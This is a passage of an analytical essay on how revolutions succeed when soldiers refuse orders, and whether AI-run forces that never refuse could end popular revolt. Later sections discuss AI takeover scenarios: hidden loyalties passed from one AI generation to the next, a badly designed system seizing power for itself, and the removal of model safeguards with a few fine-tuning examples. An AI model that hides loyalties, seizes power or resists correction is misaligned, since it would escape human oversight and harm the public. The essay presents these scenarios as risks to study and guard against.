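Rather than rely on the same luck again, China's rulers rapidly expanded the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, after 1989, as Thomson points out. When crowds protested against Covid restrictions in several cities in late 2022, paramilitary and ordinary police quickly cleared the streets. Thomson thinks this would have been impossible in 1989. The government also dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, so policing was only part of the reason the protests ended.

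### Egypt and Bahrain, 2011

In Egypt the police fought the crowds for four days and lost control of Cairo on 28 January 2011. President Hosni Mubarak's government cut off almost all internet access that day, but enormous crowds still came out. The army then moved into the streets and announced on 31 January that it would not use force against the protesters. Mubarak resigned on 11 February, after 18 days of protests.

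The generals had let Mubarak fall but kept their army together. In July 2013 they removed his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, with the support of many people who had marched in 2011. The next month security forces cleared a sit-in by Morsi's supporters in Cairo's Rabaa square and killed at least 817 people in a day, by Human Rights Watch's count. The weapons were much the same as in 2011, but the generals were now defending their own government against a crowd that many Egyptians disliked.

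In Bahrain, protesters camped at the Pearl Roundabout, in the capital, from mid-February. They made up a larger share of the population than the crowds in Egypt did. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth had found that almost no government survived a nonviolent campaign that involved 3.5 per cent of the population at its peak, and later named Bahrain as one of two exceptions. The security forces, which recruited few people from the Shia majority, stayed loyal. In March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates arrived to support them, and Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout. The government then demolished its monument, tried to remove every picture of the monument and fenced off the site.

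Other governments have also kept crowds away from the places where they matter. Russia permitted opposition rallies at sites far from the centre of Moscow. Myanmar's generals moved the capital to Naypyidaw, about 200 miles from the crowds of Yangon. In Belarus in 2020, President Alexander Lukashenko largely waited for the protesters to tire, then arrested those who kept coming. None of this requires advanced technology, and it works because a crowd can paralyse a city only until its members run out of food and money.

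### Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar, 2024 and 2025

Three governments fell to young crowds within fifteen months. In each case the army stopped protecting them, though at very different points.

Students in Bangladesh began protesting in July 2024 against a quota that reserved government jobs for the descendants of veterans. Sheikh Hasina's government sent police, paramilitary units and armed supporters of the ruling party against them. It cut off the internet for several days from 18 July and sent out the army to enforce a curfew. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces. The shutdown made it harder to report the killing but did not end the protests. By early August many army officers no longer wanted to fire on civilians, and the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman,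 told Hasina's office that his soldiers would not enforce a new curfew. On 5 August a huge crowd marched on her residence, and she left for India by helicopter.

Hasina's forces had modern surveillance tools as well as modern weapons. A Bangladeshi tribunal later tried her in her absence on charges that included ordering the use of drones, helicopters and lethal weapons against protesters. The police and paramilitaries were evidently willing to kill on a large scale. But the government could not use drones to enforce a curfew in a city the size of Dhaka, and needed the army to do it.

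In Nepal, the attempt to control communication helped start the revolt. The government blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025. Young people who were already angry about corruption filled the centre of Kathmandu on the 8th, and police shot 19 of them dead. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds burned the parliament, the supreme court and politicians' houses, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army flew ministers to safety but did not fight for the government. It took control of the streets only after Oli resigned, then helped negotiate an interim government under a former chief justice, Sushila Karki. Some protesters had debated her appointment on Discord, a chat platform. More than 70 people died in all.

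Madagascar's protests began later that month over cuts in water and electricity. The United Nations counted at least 22 dead in the first days. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and administration, urged other troops to refuse orders to shoot and joined the crowd in the capital. President Andry Rajoelina fled. On 14 October parliament voted to impeach him, and CAPSAT's Colonel Michael Randrianirina took power. CAPSAT had also helped Rajoelina into office in 2009. This was as much a coup as a revolution, since the crowds made the president vulnerable but an officer decided who would replace him.

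Beissinger prefers to call such revolts "unarmed" rather than "nonviolent", and the fires in Kathmandu show why. In *The Evolving Study of Revolution* (2023), he argues that scholars have studied violent and nonviolent revolutions separately, although the two often occur together, and have almost entirely ignored riots. He had noticed riots returning even before these events. Online organisers can assemble a crowd without leaders, but then nobody can restrain it. Riots also give a government an excuse to shoot, as the armed squads in Moscow did in 1905, though Nepal's government fell before it could use that excuse.

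### Iran, December 2025 and January 2026

On 28 December 2025 shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops after the currency fell to a record low. Protests spread to every province within two weeks, and many people demanded an end to the Islamic Republic. On 8 January, when the crowds were largest, the government cut almost all internet and telephone connections. That night and the next, the Revolutionary Guards, their volunteer militia and the police fired live ammunition into crowds in many cities.

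The government reported 3,117 dead, including members of its forces. HRANA, a news agency run by human rights activists, had counted about 7,000 deaths by February, and some estimates were several times higher. Even the official figure, which covers a few weeks, is higher than the 2,781 deaths Baghi counted for the whole revolution of 1978 and 1979. By mid-January the killing had driven most people off the streets.

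No sizeable unit changed sides. By 2026 the commanders of the Revolutionary Guards had wealth and power to lose, and they risked punishment for earlier killings. The crowds of 1978 faced a Shah who held back from using full force, and they had months to try to win over his conscripts, whereas the decisive shooting in 2026 took two nights.

The shutdown probably made the killing more effective. People in one district could not easily learn what was happening in the next, and the first videos reached the outside world slowly. The authorities also jammed some of the satellite terminals smuggled in to get round the blackout, and used cameras and phone records to find protesters afterwards. But Egypt and Bangladesh had shut down the internet too, and their governments fell. The difference in Iran was that thousands of armed men were willing to go on shooting. Iran is therefore good evidence that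 a government with loyal forces can still crush a very large revolt, but much weaker evidence on whether surveillance could replace those forces.

### Syria and the cheap drone

Rebels have found new weapons too, and small drones come close to the cheap weapon that Orwell hoped for. In Syria, the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) spent several years building drones from commercial and 3D-printed parts in workshops in the north-western province of Idlib. On 27 November 2024 HTS led an offensive towards Aleppo. Its drone unit, the Shaheen (Falcon) Brigades, struck vehicles, artillery and command posts behind the government's lines. Aleppo fell within three days, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December, when President Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow.

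The Syrian army had survived thirteen years of war, but it collapsed in twelve days. Drones helped to break the front around Aleppo, where officers lost contact with their units and soldiers began to flee. Drones explain less of the later collapse, because many soldiers further south took off their uniforms before any rebels reached them, and Damascus fell with hardly any fighting.

The army had been declining for years. Conscripts earned a few tens of dollars a month, and many officers lived by taking bribes at checkpoints. Assad announced a 50 per cent pay rise on 4 December, a week into the offensive. He had depended on Russian aircraft and on fighters from Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah, but Russia was now busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah that autumn. All of this was visible before Damascus fell, so Syria fits the conditional rule without circular reasoning.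 It is also another counterexample to the absolute claim, because this time an armed revolution overthrew a government that had jets, tanks and chemical weapons.

Myanmar is a better test of the drone itself. The army seized power there in 2021 and shot protesters, many of whom went to the countryside and took up arms, as Beissinger's theory would predict. In October 2023 an alliance of rebel groups used commercial drones to bomb army posts in the north-east and captured dozens of them. Within about a year the army had bought large numbers of drones and jammers, and during 2025 it recovered some of the lost ground. As Orwell's rule would predict, the cheap weapon gave the rebels an advantage only until the army could counter it.

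### Why campaigns now fail more often

While armed rebels gained a new weapon, unarmed crowds became less likely to succeed. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence had succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s, but less than 34 per cent of the time since 2010. Armed campaigns had succeeded only about 8 per cent of the time since 2010. A preliminary count published by The New York Times in 2022 put the success rate of mass protest movements in the early 2020s at about one in six. Beissinger also sees a recent drop in success.

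The rate for 2020 to 2022 rests on few campaigns and predates the revolutions in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar. The 2010s also had more new campaigns than any earlier decade on record, so the number of successes fell less than the rate did. Researchers also differ in which events they count. HSE University's (2025) database of revolutionary episodes from 2000 to 2024, for example, includes only those with at least 1,000 participants. Leaving out small and hopeless attempts raises the measured success rate.

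Still, definitions alone cannot explain a fall from about two-thirds to one-third, since Chenoweth used the same ones throughout. Part of the explanation may be that many of the divided, half-democratic governments that were easier to overthrow fell in the 1990s and 2000s. Beissinger told Maisano that protesters now confront more repressive governments that large crowds alone do not easily move. These governments also have stronger foreign support. Russia and China supply their allies with money, weapons and training, and Russia has sometimes sent troops, while the United States has lost much of its interest in promoting democracy.

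Chenoweth put more weight on changes in the campaigns themselves. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent in the 2010s. Campaigns also relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, which had done so much damage to the Shah. On Chenoweth's account, the internet weakened movements even where the police did not use it, because organisers could fill a square through social media within days without first building an organisation that could negotiate, change tactics or survive arrests.

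Beissinger thinks that digital technology mostly disrupted governments until about 2015, and that governments have since used it increasingly to identify dissenters and stop protests before they grow. China and Russia have also exported systems for doing this. If Beissinger is right, the figures may understate how much this technology helps governments, because a protest that the police prevent isn't counted as a failure.

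The dates fit poorly with technology as the main cause. The success rate Chenoweth measured was already falling in a decade when, according to Beissinger, protesters still had the advantage online for the first half. Ten-year averages are too coarse to settle the matter, since the worst failures could have come after 2015. But armed campaigns also did badly in those years, which suggests causes that affect both kinds of revolt, such as foreign support for governments. In August 2024, Hasina had surveillance, drones and control of the internet, but she still had to ask a general whether his soldiers would enforce the curfew.

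## The claim that machines will replace soldiers who might refuse, 1969 to 2026

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that every government depended on the kind of cooperation that Sheikh Hasina lost in August 2024. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she responded to theorists who had been saying since the beginning of the century that revolution became less likely as governments' weapons became more destructive. She thought that the many revolutions of the previous seventy years contradicted them, but she allowed that robot soldiers could one day prove them right.

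### Power, violence and robot soldiers

Arendt defined power as what people have when they act together, and said it lasts only while enough of them keep supporting the group or institution. She defined violence as the use of tools to force others. Power always needs many people, but violence can, up to a point, work without them. A robber with a gun has the means of violence but no power, while a large majority can silence a minority without violence.

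Arendt thought a government's power depended on obedience rather than on its guns, though it is easy to suppose otherwise because governments normally have both power and guns. She thought the gap between a state's weapons and whatever people could find for themselves had always been so enormous that technical improvements hardly mattered. The government won as long as soldiers and police obeyed, but once they stopped, its weapons were useless to it and often changed hands, as they did within hours in Hungary in 1956. She thought rebels usually got their arms after a government had begun to disintegrate, when they often did not need them.

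She took one example from May 1968, when student protests and a general strike brought the French government close to collapse. President de Gaulle left Paris secretly to see General Massu, who had commanded the paratroopers in Algiers. Arendt argued that de Gaulle went to ask for support, and that he won it by making concessions such as an amnesty for General Raoul Salan, a leader of the failed coup of 1961. If commands had been enough, he could have stayed in Paris. She admitted that little was known about the negotiations.

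Her view is close to Chorley's conditional rule and has a similar weakness. She wrote that a government's loss of power often becomes visible only in a direct confrontation, so her theory is not much help in predicting which governments will fall.

Arendt thought that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, who stayed in control by organising to support one another, not through better weapons as such. A totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they "would eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. She kept the passage when she expanded the essay into the book *On Violence* (1970), which Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes.

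Arendt did not say when this might happen, but she cited the British engineer M. W. Thring, who had predicted in 1968 that robots would make human soldiers completely obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, every army still consists mainly of people. Thring was badly wrong about the date, but this does not affect Arendt's point about what would follow if such machines existed.

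Arendt argued that violence can destroy power but can never create it. She believed Stalin's successors relaxed the terror because it was leading to the paralysis of the whole country, not because they feared an insurrection, which terror prevents very well. A ruler with robot soldiers might therefore be safe from revolt but govern a country where hardly anything worked, unless machines did the ordinary work too.

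### From robot soldiers to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, Berkowitz (2022) applied Arendt's exception to AI and drones. He thought they would greatly help regimes that relied on violence instead of power. By then, others had reached the same idea independently of Arendt.

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic drew on the laws of war to call for a ban on weapons that could choose and attack targets without human control. One of their reasons was that machines have no emotions. They argued that compassion can stop a soldier from killing civilians, and that a dictator who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will turn on him, but would not have that worry with fully autonomous weapons. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch considered policing as well as war and argued that these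 weapons would threaten the right of peaceful assembly.

In a 2014 essay for Quartz, the economist Noah Smith argued that guns had given ordinary people political weight because armies needed masses of infantry, and that "people power" would become obsolete once robot armies were more cost-effective than human ones. Boix, in *AI and democracy*, also thinks that successive military technologies have shifted the balance of power between states and their citizens. Smith's argument reverses part of Orwell's rule about cheap weapons. Cheap robots help whoever can buy a great many of them, because the buyer does not have to persuade anyone to carry a weapon.

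Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) extended the argument from soldiers to workers. The theory he found most useful is that elites accepted democracy partly because crowds, strikers and reluctant conscripts could do them so much harm. If machines did nearly all the work and also suppressed protests, elites would have much less reason to make concessions. He warned against trusting any such theory too much, but estimated about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people would live in democracies a thousand years from now.

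*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a tyrant. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If each agency replaces people with machines because the machines are cheaper or a rival country has them, that need could disappear without anyone planning it.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about how people could deliberately use AI to seize power, but it also covers what would protect the new rulers afterwards. It argues that even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society, and that sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of them with systems loyal to one person.

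The argument reached its widest audience in January 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay argues that today's autocracies can be only so repressive, because they need people to carry out orders and there are often limits to how inhumane people will be, but that autocracies with powerful AI would not have this problem. Amodei imagined millions or billions of armed drones, some of them following every citizen around. Later that year, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* made the more modest claim that trained professionals are "more likely to object" to unlawful orders than an automated drone army.

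Most of these writers rely on the same four premises:

1. To coerce a population, a ruler needs the cooperation of many people.
2. Those people can refuse.
3. Machines will be able to do their work.
4. The machines will not refuse.

If all four are true, a ruler with enough machines can no longer lose an army because its soldiers refuse orders, and popular revolution loses its most common route to success. The weapons need not be better, since a machine that fired the magazine rifle of 1895 would be enough if it always obeyed. The argument accepts what Chorley said about armies and predicts that an automated army would always stay intact.

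Arendt, Human Rights Watch, Forethought and Amodei state firmly that rulers depend on people who can refuse. Kulveit's group and Garfinkel give at least as much weight to workers and taxpayers as to soldiers. The authors differ more about the machines.

| Author | Will machines be able to do the work? | Will they refuse? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arendt | Conceivably | No, which she took for granted | No date of her own |
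| Human Rights Watch | Yes, unless governments ban such weapons | No, because they lack compassion | 20 to 30 years from 2012 |
| Smith | Yes | No, which he took for granted | When robots become more cost-effective than infantry |
| Garfinkel | Yes, eventually | No, by implication | Unsure; he cited a survey that suggested within 150 years |
| Forethought | Plausibly | It depends on how people design them | Plausibly 5 or 10 years from 2025 |
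| Kulveit and colleagues | Yes, bit by bit | Not central to their argument | No date |
| Amodei | Yes, if progress continues | Not in an autocracy, though democracies could build them differently | A few years from 2026 |

### Do rulers need many people?

Sometimes a ruler needs only a small number of loyal soldiers. Ebert's government retook Berlin in January 1919 with a few thousand volunteers. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other units from intervening. A ruler who already has enough loyal soldiers gains much less from machines than one who, like Hasina, has to rely on soldiers who might refuse. But revolutions have usually overthrown rulers whose forces were in doubt, so the premise holds in the cases that matter most.

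A ruler also needs civilian workers. Robot troops would have been no better than the Shah's soldiers at replacing striking oil workers. Forethought answers that AI workers might replace strikers too, which would make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. A LessWrong essay, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, likewise lists an economy that depends less on human labour alongside surveillance and autonomous weapons. This fills the gap in the argument, but it requires much more technology, because the ruler would have to automate oilfields, railways and power stations as well as the army. Until then, a general strike could still hurt a government whose army stayed loyal.

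It is also uncertain how much the fear of revolt has restrained rulers. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations for the rise of democracy and concludes that this fear was probably not the main cause. It cites evidence that countries with heavily armed citizens are not especially likely to be democratic. This is weak evidence, since revolutions have mostly won through crowds, strikes and refusal to obey, not through widespread gun ownership.

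Von Knebel has better evidence for another explanation, that rulers gave people the vote because they needed them to fight foreign wars. Most European universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. If he is right, automated armies could weaken democracy even in a country where nobody had considered rebelling. So although he doubts part of the argument, he reaches much the same conclusion about democracy.

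### How often do people refuse?

People can refuse orders, but very often they obey. In Beijing in 1989 and in Iran in January 2026, enough men obeyed orders to kill protesters for the crackdown to succeed. Arendt thought that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in "massacre and submission" if he had faced Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany instead of Britain. Automation would therefore remove a protection that determined rulers have already overcome repeatedly. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. Amodei's weaker claim, that people often have limits, is closer to the evidence.

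Emotion can restrain soldiers, as Human Rights Watch says, but it can also make them more willing to shoot, as fear and anger did in Moscow in 1905. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do because they would not act from fear or revenge. A machine would not panic and fire on a crowd. But it would not be swayed by flowers in its gun barrel either, and if it were ordered to shoot, it would not spend a troubled night afterwards, as the soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment did before they mutinied.

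Soldiers who can disobey a tyrant can also disobey an elected government. Forethought puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at more than 200, and in 2013 Egypt's generals removed an elected president. Forces that reliably obeyed the constitution would protect a democracy from its own officers. Whether replacing soldiers with machines would be an improvement depends on who controls the machines and what rules they follow.

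### Can machines do the work?

Amodei, the argument's best-known advocate, made it before the weapons it describes existed. In January 2026 he noted that most of the drones in use in Ukraine were not fully autonomous, and wrote that such weapons "are coming, but not here today". His timescale depends on progress in AI generally. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes hisIew that AI would become better than humans "at essentially everything". He thought this could not be more than a few years away if progress continued, though many of the social consequences might take a few years longer.

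Critics have accused Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, according to The Decoder, and others have pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Amodei's interests are a good reason to compare his dates with other people's. Forethought's range of 5 or 10 years is longer but not reassuring, though it also reflects what many people in the industry were saying.

Thring's failed forecast is a reason to distrust all such dates, but a limited one, because he was writing before any computer could hold a conversation or recognise a face. Amodei points out that by 2026, AI models had gone in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. But a model that can write code still needs a body to search a flat or drag a protester into a van. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which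 mass production might reduce to less than $1. It accepts that robots still need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

Armies have reason to adopt armed machines slowly, since generals who have spent their careers learning whom to trust will want to test a machine thoroughly before arming it. Forethought expects competition to overcome this caution, especially in a war or a crisis, when falling behind an enemy seems more dangerous than a coup. Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel in the near term, but the two studies he cites as support are from 2010 and 2014. Partial replacement would still leave some people who could refuse, and the effect of their refusal would depend on how well the machines could operate without them.

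Rebels might acquire the machines too. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will be widely available to groups other than governments within about two decades. Fear of the public might then restrain rulers again, but many more people would have dangerous weapons. Amodei replies that drones can only counter drones if both sides have comparably powerful AI, which ordinary people would not have. The Myanmar army's recovery partly supports his argument, but both sides used human operators, so the fighting is only a rough guide to a contest between autonomous weapons.

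Amodei thinks that even if several countries had powerful AI and none could conquer the others, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each government could still repress its own people. He also thinks that AI might prevent revolts from starting. A system that could read all of a country's messages might list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly, and detect disloyal groups before they grew. Soldiers' loyalty would matter much less if no large crowd ever formed. The police would still have to arrest the people on the list, but an officer would find it much easier to arrest people one at a time at home than to fire into a crowded square.

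### Would the machines obey the ruler?

Machines that would not be swayed by a crowd might still disobey the president. Forethought worries that whoever builds them could give them a secret loyalty. An AI company's chief executive, for example, might have each generation of AI systems hide this loyalty in the next, until it reached the army's robots. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, the head of a government AI project uses combat robots to surround the White House, and the generals cannot override the robots' orders. Hackers might also take over many machines at once if the machines ran similar software.

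The systems might also pursue aims that nobody intended. In a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's report, *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it to do so and cannot easily have people control it at the same time, which would make it very easy for a badly designed system to take power for itself. Forethought agrees that this could happen and thinks such a coup might succeed for a while before the machines removed its leader.

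These are good reasons for a dictator to hesitate, but they are little reassurance to the public. The overthrow of a ruler by a programmer or a rogue system is not a popular revolution, and the new ruler may be just as hard to remove.

Mutiny also could not spread among machines as it spread from one barracks to the next in Petrograd, because thousands of copies of the same system, given the same order in the same situation, would mostly respond alike. A crowd would find few waverers to win over. The crucial choice would come years earlier, when someone decided what the system should refuse to do.

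### Systems that refuse

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or insert secret loyalties into other systems. It also recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military machines to seize power, that armies buy these machines from more than one supplier, and that outside auditors search the systems for hidden loyalties.

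Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, already includes a version of this idea. The company published it in January 2026 and uses it in training. It observes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by methods widely recognised as fair, whether elections, courts and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

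Anthropic's constitution for its AI models challenges the premise that machines will not refuse. In principle, a machine could refuse more reliably than a soldier, because it has no family for a ruler to threaten and no pension to lose. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and a developer could train a military model on other rules. Forethought noted in 2025 that armies designed their AI systems purely to follow instructions and left human operators to judge whether an order was legal. Commanders may not want a weapon that might refuse orders. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each claim that the law is on their side. An official could also use an AI adviser to word an illegal order so that it looked legal.

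A machine that follows the law would protect a democracy better than it would protect people under a dictator, because the dictator makes the law. Hasina's curfew was an official order, and a police robot built to obey the law might well have enforced it. Forethought says its recommendations are for democracies. Anthropic's test of legitimacy would protect people in a dictatorship better, but few dictators would buy a system that applied it to them.

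The strongest reply to all of these proposals is that whoever controls a system can retrain or replace it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from one of OpenAI's models with ten training examples, for less than twenty cents. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to resist retraining or shutdown, even when it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, in which case it should stop helping. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing, and people must then be able to correct it, but this also lets a thief or a tyrant remove the model's scruples.

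Replacing a disobedient model may be easier still. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, though it said its contract kept similar limits. Anthropic went to court. The dispute was about a company's terms, not a model's refusal, but a government could respond to a disobedient model in the same way. By contrast, when China's leaders replaced General Xu in 1989, they still needed thousands of other soldiers to obey.

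Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but expects them to prevent many attempts to seize power. A president cannot rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and courts, companies and legislators might defend rules that also protect them. Some leaders would try only if they found an easy opportunity, so safeguards might stop them even if a more determined leader could remove those safeguards. This argument is persuasive for a country where such institutions still work, but less so where one person already controls the courts and the companies.

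Amodei proposes that judges or a legal review panel have access to an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that designers train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. The switch would work only if the ruler had not disconnected it and technicians were willing to keep it connected. He would also ban the police and the army from using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. A president could break that law too, but as long as it was obeyed, the government would have to send people to clear a square of protesters.

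## How far the historical record bears on AI-run forces

More than a century ago, people said that the magazine rifle had made revolution hopeless. Later, people said the same of tanks and bombers, but revolutions kept succeeding. A sceptic can therefore argue that Amodei's claim about machines will probably fail too. This argument is a reasonable starting point, but its strength depends on which of the earlier claims failed, and why.

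Some of these past claims have held up. Engels's claim that barricades had become largely obsolete as a tactic has survived, and so has Chorley's rule that an uprising cannot defeat an intact army, although Cuba is a possible counterexample. The claim that new weapons made popular revolution impossible did fail, but few careful writers made it, so there are fewer failed predictions than sceptics of such claims suppose.

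The past predictions also failed for much the same reason. Each new weapon made troops deadlier, but governments still fell because the troops or their commanders did not make full use of it. Several failures with the same cause are not much better evidence than one if a new technology might remove that cause.

The sceptic's better argument is that rebels adapt. When one method stopped working, they found another that hardly anyone had predicted, such as guerrilla war in the countryside or huge unarmed crowds in the capital. They might also find a way round automated forces, even if nobody can describe it yet. This argument deserves some weight, but adapting took decades, and most of the new methods still worked because soldiers eventually surrendered, stood aside or changed sides.

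### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let *d* be the chance that a government's forces fail to act against a revolt, either because soldiers refuse or because nobody gives the order. Suppose that a revolt wins 80 per cent of the time if the forces fail to act and 5 per cent of the time if they fight. Then:

chance of winning = 0.80 × *d* + 0.05 × (1 − *d*)

If *d* is 40 per cent, the first part comes to 32 per cent and the second to 3 per cent, so revolts win 35 per cent of the time.

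| Change | *d* | Chance of winning if the forces fight | Revolts that win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5% | 35% |
| Better weapons | 40% | 1% | 32.6% |
| Automation | 10% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Both | 10% | 1% | 8.9% |

When troops fight, the better weapons make them five times harder to beat, but this hardly changes how often revolts succeed overall, because most victories came when the troops did not fight. Even if a weapon made troops who fought unbeatable, revolts would still succeed 32 per cent of the time. The magazine rifle and the tank had roughly this effect. Automation leaves the weapons unchanged but removes people who might have refused to fight, which cuts the success rate of revolts by almost two-thirds.

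Someone who saw revolutions continue after better weapons arrived would therefore have learned very little about automation, and might not even have noticed that the weapons had any effect. Distinguishing a success rate of 35 per cent from one of 32.6 per cent would take several thousand revolts in each period, before and after the change, and Beissinger's data cover only 345.

The result depends heavily on how far automation lowers *d*. If automation lowered *d* only to 37 per cent, it would matter about as much as the better weapons did. That might happen in an army that replaced some of its infantry with robots but still needed most of its people.

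Weapons also affect obedience, but the model treats the two as separate. A long-range rifle keeps soldiers out of talking distance of a crowd, and artillery let about a hundred Cossacks do the work of a much larger force. If a new weapon cut the 5 per cent to 1 per cent and also lowered *d* from 40 to 30 per cent, revolts would win about 25 per cent of the time. Some past weapons probably did both, so old weapons and AI differ less sharply than they appear to in the table. A weapon can also raise *d*, since a gunner may be more reluctant to shell his own city than to push back a crowd.

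Figures are available on the related question of how armies respond to mass protests. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) identifies forty cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a dictator faced a mostly peaceful mass movement that the police had failed to stop, and records how the army first responded and what happened next.

| Army's first response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democratic transition within three years |
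|---|---|---|---|
| Repressed the protests | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Stood aside or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The army failed the ruler in 21 of the 40 cases, so the nearest equivalent of *d* is just over half. Most rulers fell even when the army repressed the protests, whereas in the invented example revolts had only a 5 per cent chance against forces that fight. With these rates, cutting *d* to 10 per cent would lower the share of rulers who fell from 78 per cent to about 66 per cent, a much smaller effect than in the example.

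But a ruler's departure is not necessarily a revolution. In Poland in 1970, the army and police crushed a shipyard workers' rising. The party leader's colleagues then replaced him, and the regime carried on. The table also records only the army's first response. Iran in 1978 counts as repression, although the army declared itself neutral the following February, and so does Venezuela in 1958, although mutinies followed the crackdown. So the figure of 12 out of 19 overstates how often crowds beat an army that went on fighting, while the invented 5 per cent may well be too low. Croissant and colleagues found that rulers who fell despite repression mostly fell under pressure from within their coalition, and robots would not necessarily protect a ruler from such pressure.

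### What disabled past governments

The next table sorts fifteen successful revolutions, including two wars of independence, by what did most to disable the government.

| What chiefly disabled the government | Revolutions | Would automated forces close this route? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by soldiers or police | Russia 1917, Germany 1918, Philippines 1986, Egypt 2011, Bangladesh 2024, Nepal 2025, Madagascar 2025 | Mostly, if few people were left who could refuse |
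| Paralysed commanders or a hesitant ruler | France in February 1848, East Germany 1989 | Partly, since somebody must still give the order |
| Exhaustion in war | United States 1783, China 1949, Cuba 1959, Algeria 1962 | Partly, since machines do not lose heart but do cost money |
| Economic stoppage | Iran 1979 | No, unless machines also did the strikers' work |
| Loss of foreign support | Syria 2024 | No, and some rulers would depend on foreigners more |

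Several of these classifications are debatable. Strikes had crippled the Shah's government before a mutiny brought it down. Assad had lost much of his foreign help, but his soldiers also deserted. Nepal could go in either of the first two rows, because the army stood aside and the prime minister resigned within two days.

Refusal played a large part in most of these revolutions. Soldiers or guardsmen stood aside, deserted or changed sides on a large scale in at least eleven of the fifteen, counting China, Iran, Syria and France in 1848. The clearest cases of an army that mostly obeyed and still lost are the American and Algerian wars, in which the defeated government could withdraw. The frequency of refusal is the best historical evidence for the claim about AI-run forces. If machines made refusal impossible, they would also weaken several of the other routes to a successful revolution, because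 those routes usually led to refusal in the end.

Commanders of AI-run forces could still hesitate to order them to fire. If the forces in Leipzig in 1989 had been robots, they too would have stood idle while officials waited for Krenz to ring back. The Shah might have been just as unwilling to order a massacre by machines. But a ruler with machines could give the order without going through a general or a district party chief, so fewer people would have the chance to hesitate. He could also set the machines in advance to fire if a crowd passed a certain street, so nobody would have to decide on the night.

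In long wars, machines would remove some of the pressure Mack described, because fewer conscripts' families would ask what the sacrifice was for. The government would still have to pay to replace lost machines.

Strikes and other forms of civilian non-cooperation look like the most promising of the remaining routes. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* says every autocrat relies on the help of business elites, state media and civil servants, as well as soldiers and police. Nennstiel (2025), in *Interacting with Security Forces*, reviewed recent research on disobedience among soldiers and police and concluded that nonviolent resistance must be able to continue without it. That advice is sensible for people facing automated forces, but hard to follow. Machines that never tired or sympathised with strikers might keep them at work longer than the Shah's troops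 did, though they could not make them work well.

### Armed machines in 2026

Ukraine has by far the most experience with ground robots. Its robots carried out over 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Very few of these missions involve shooting. In one brigade with a dedicated robot battalion, about 95 per cent of tasks were deliveries or evacuations and 2 per cent were combat (Bidochko 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*).

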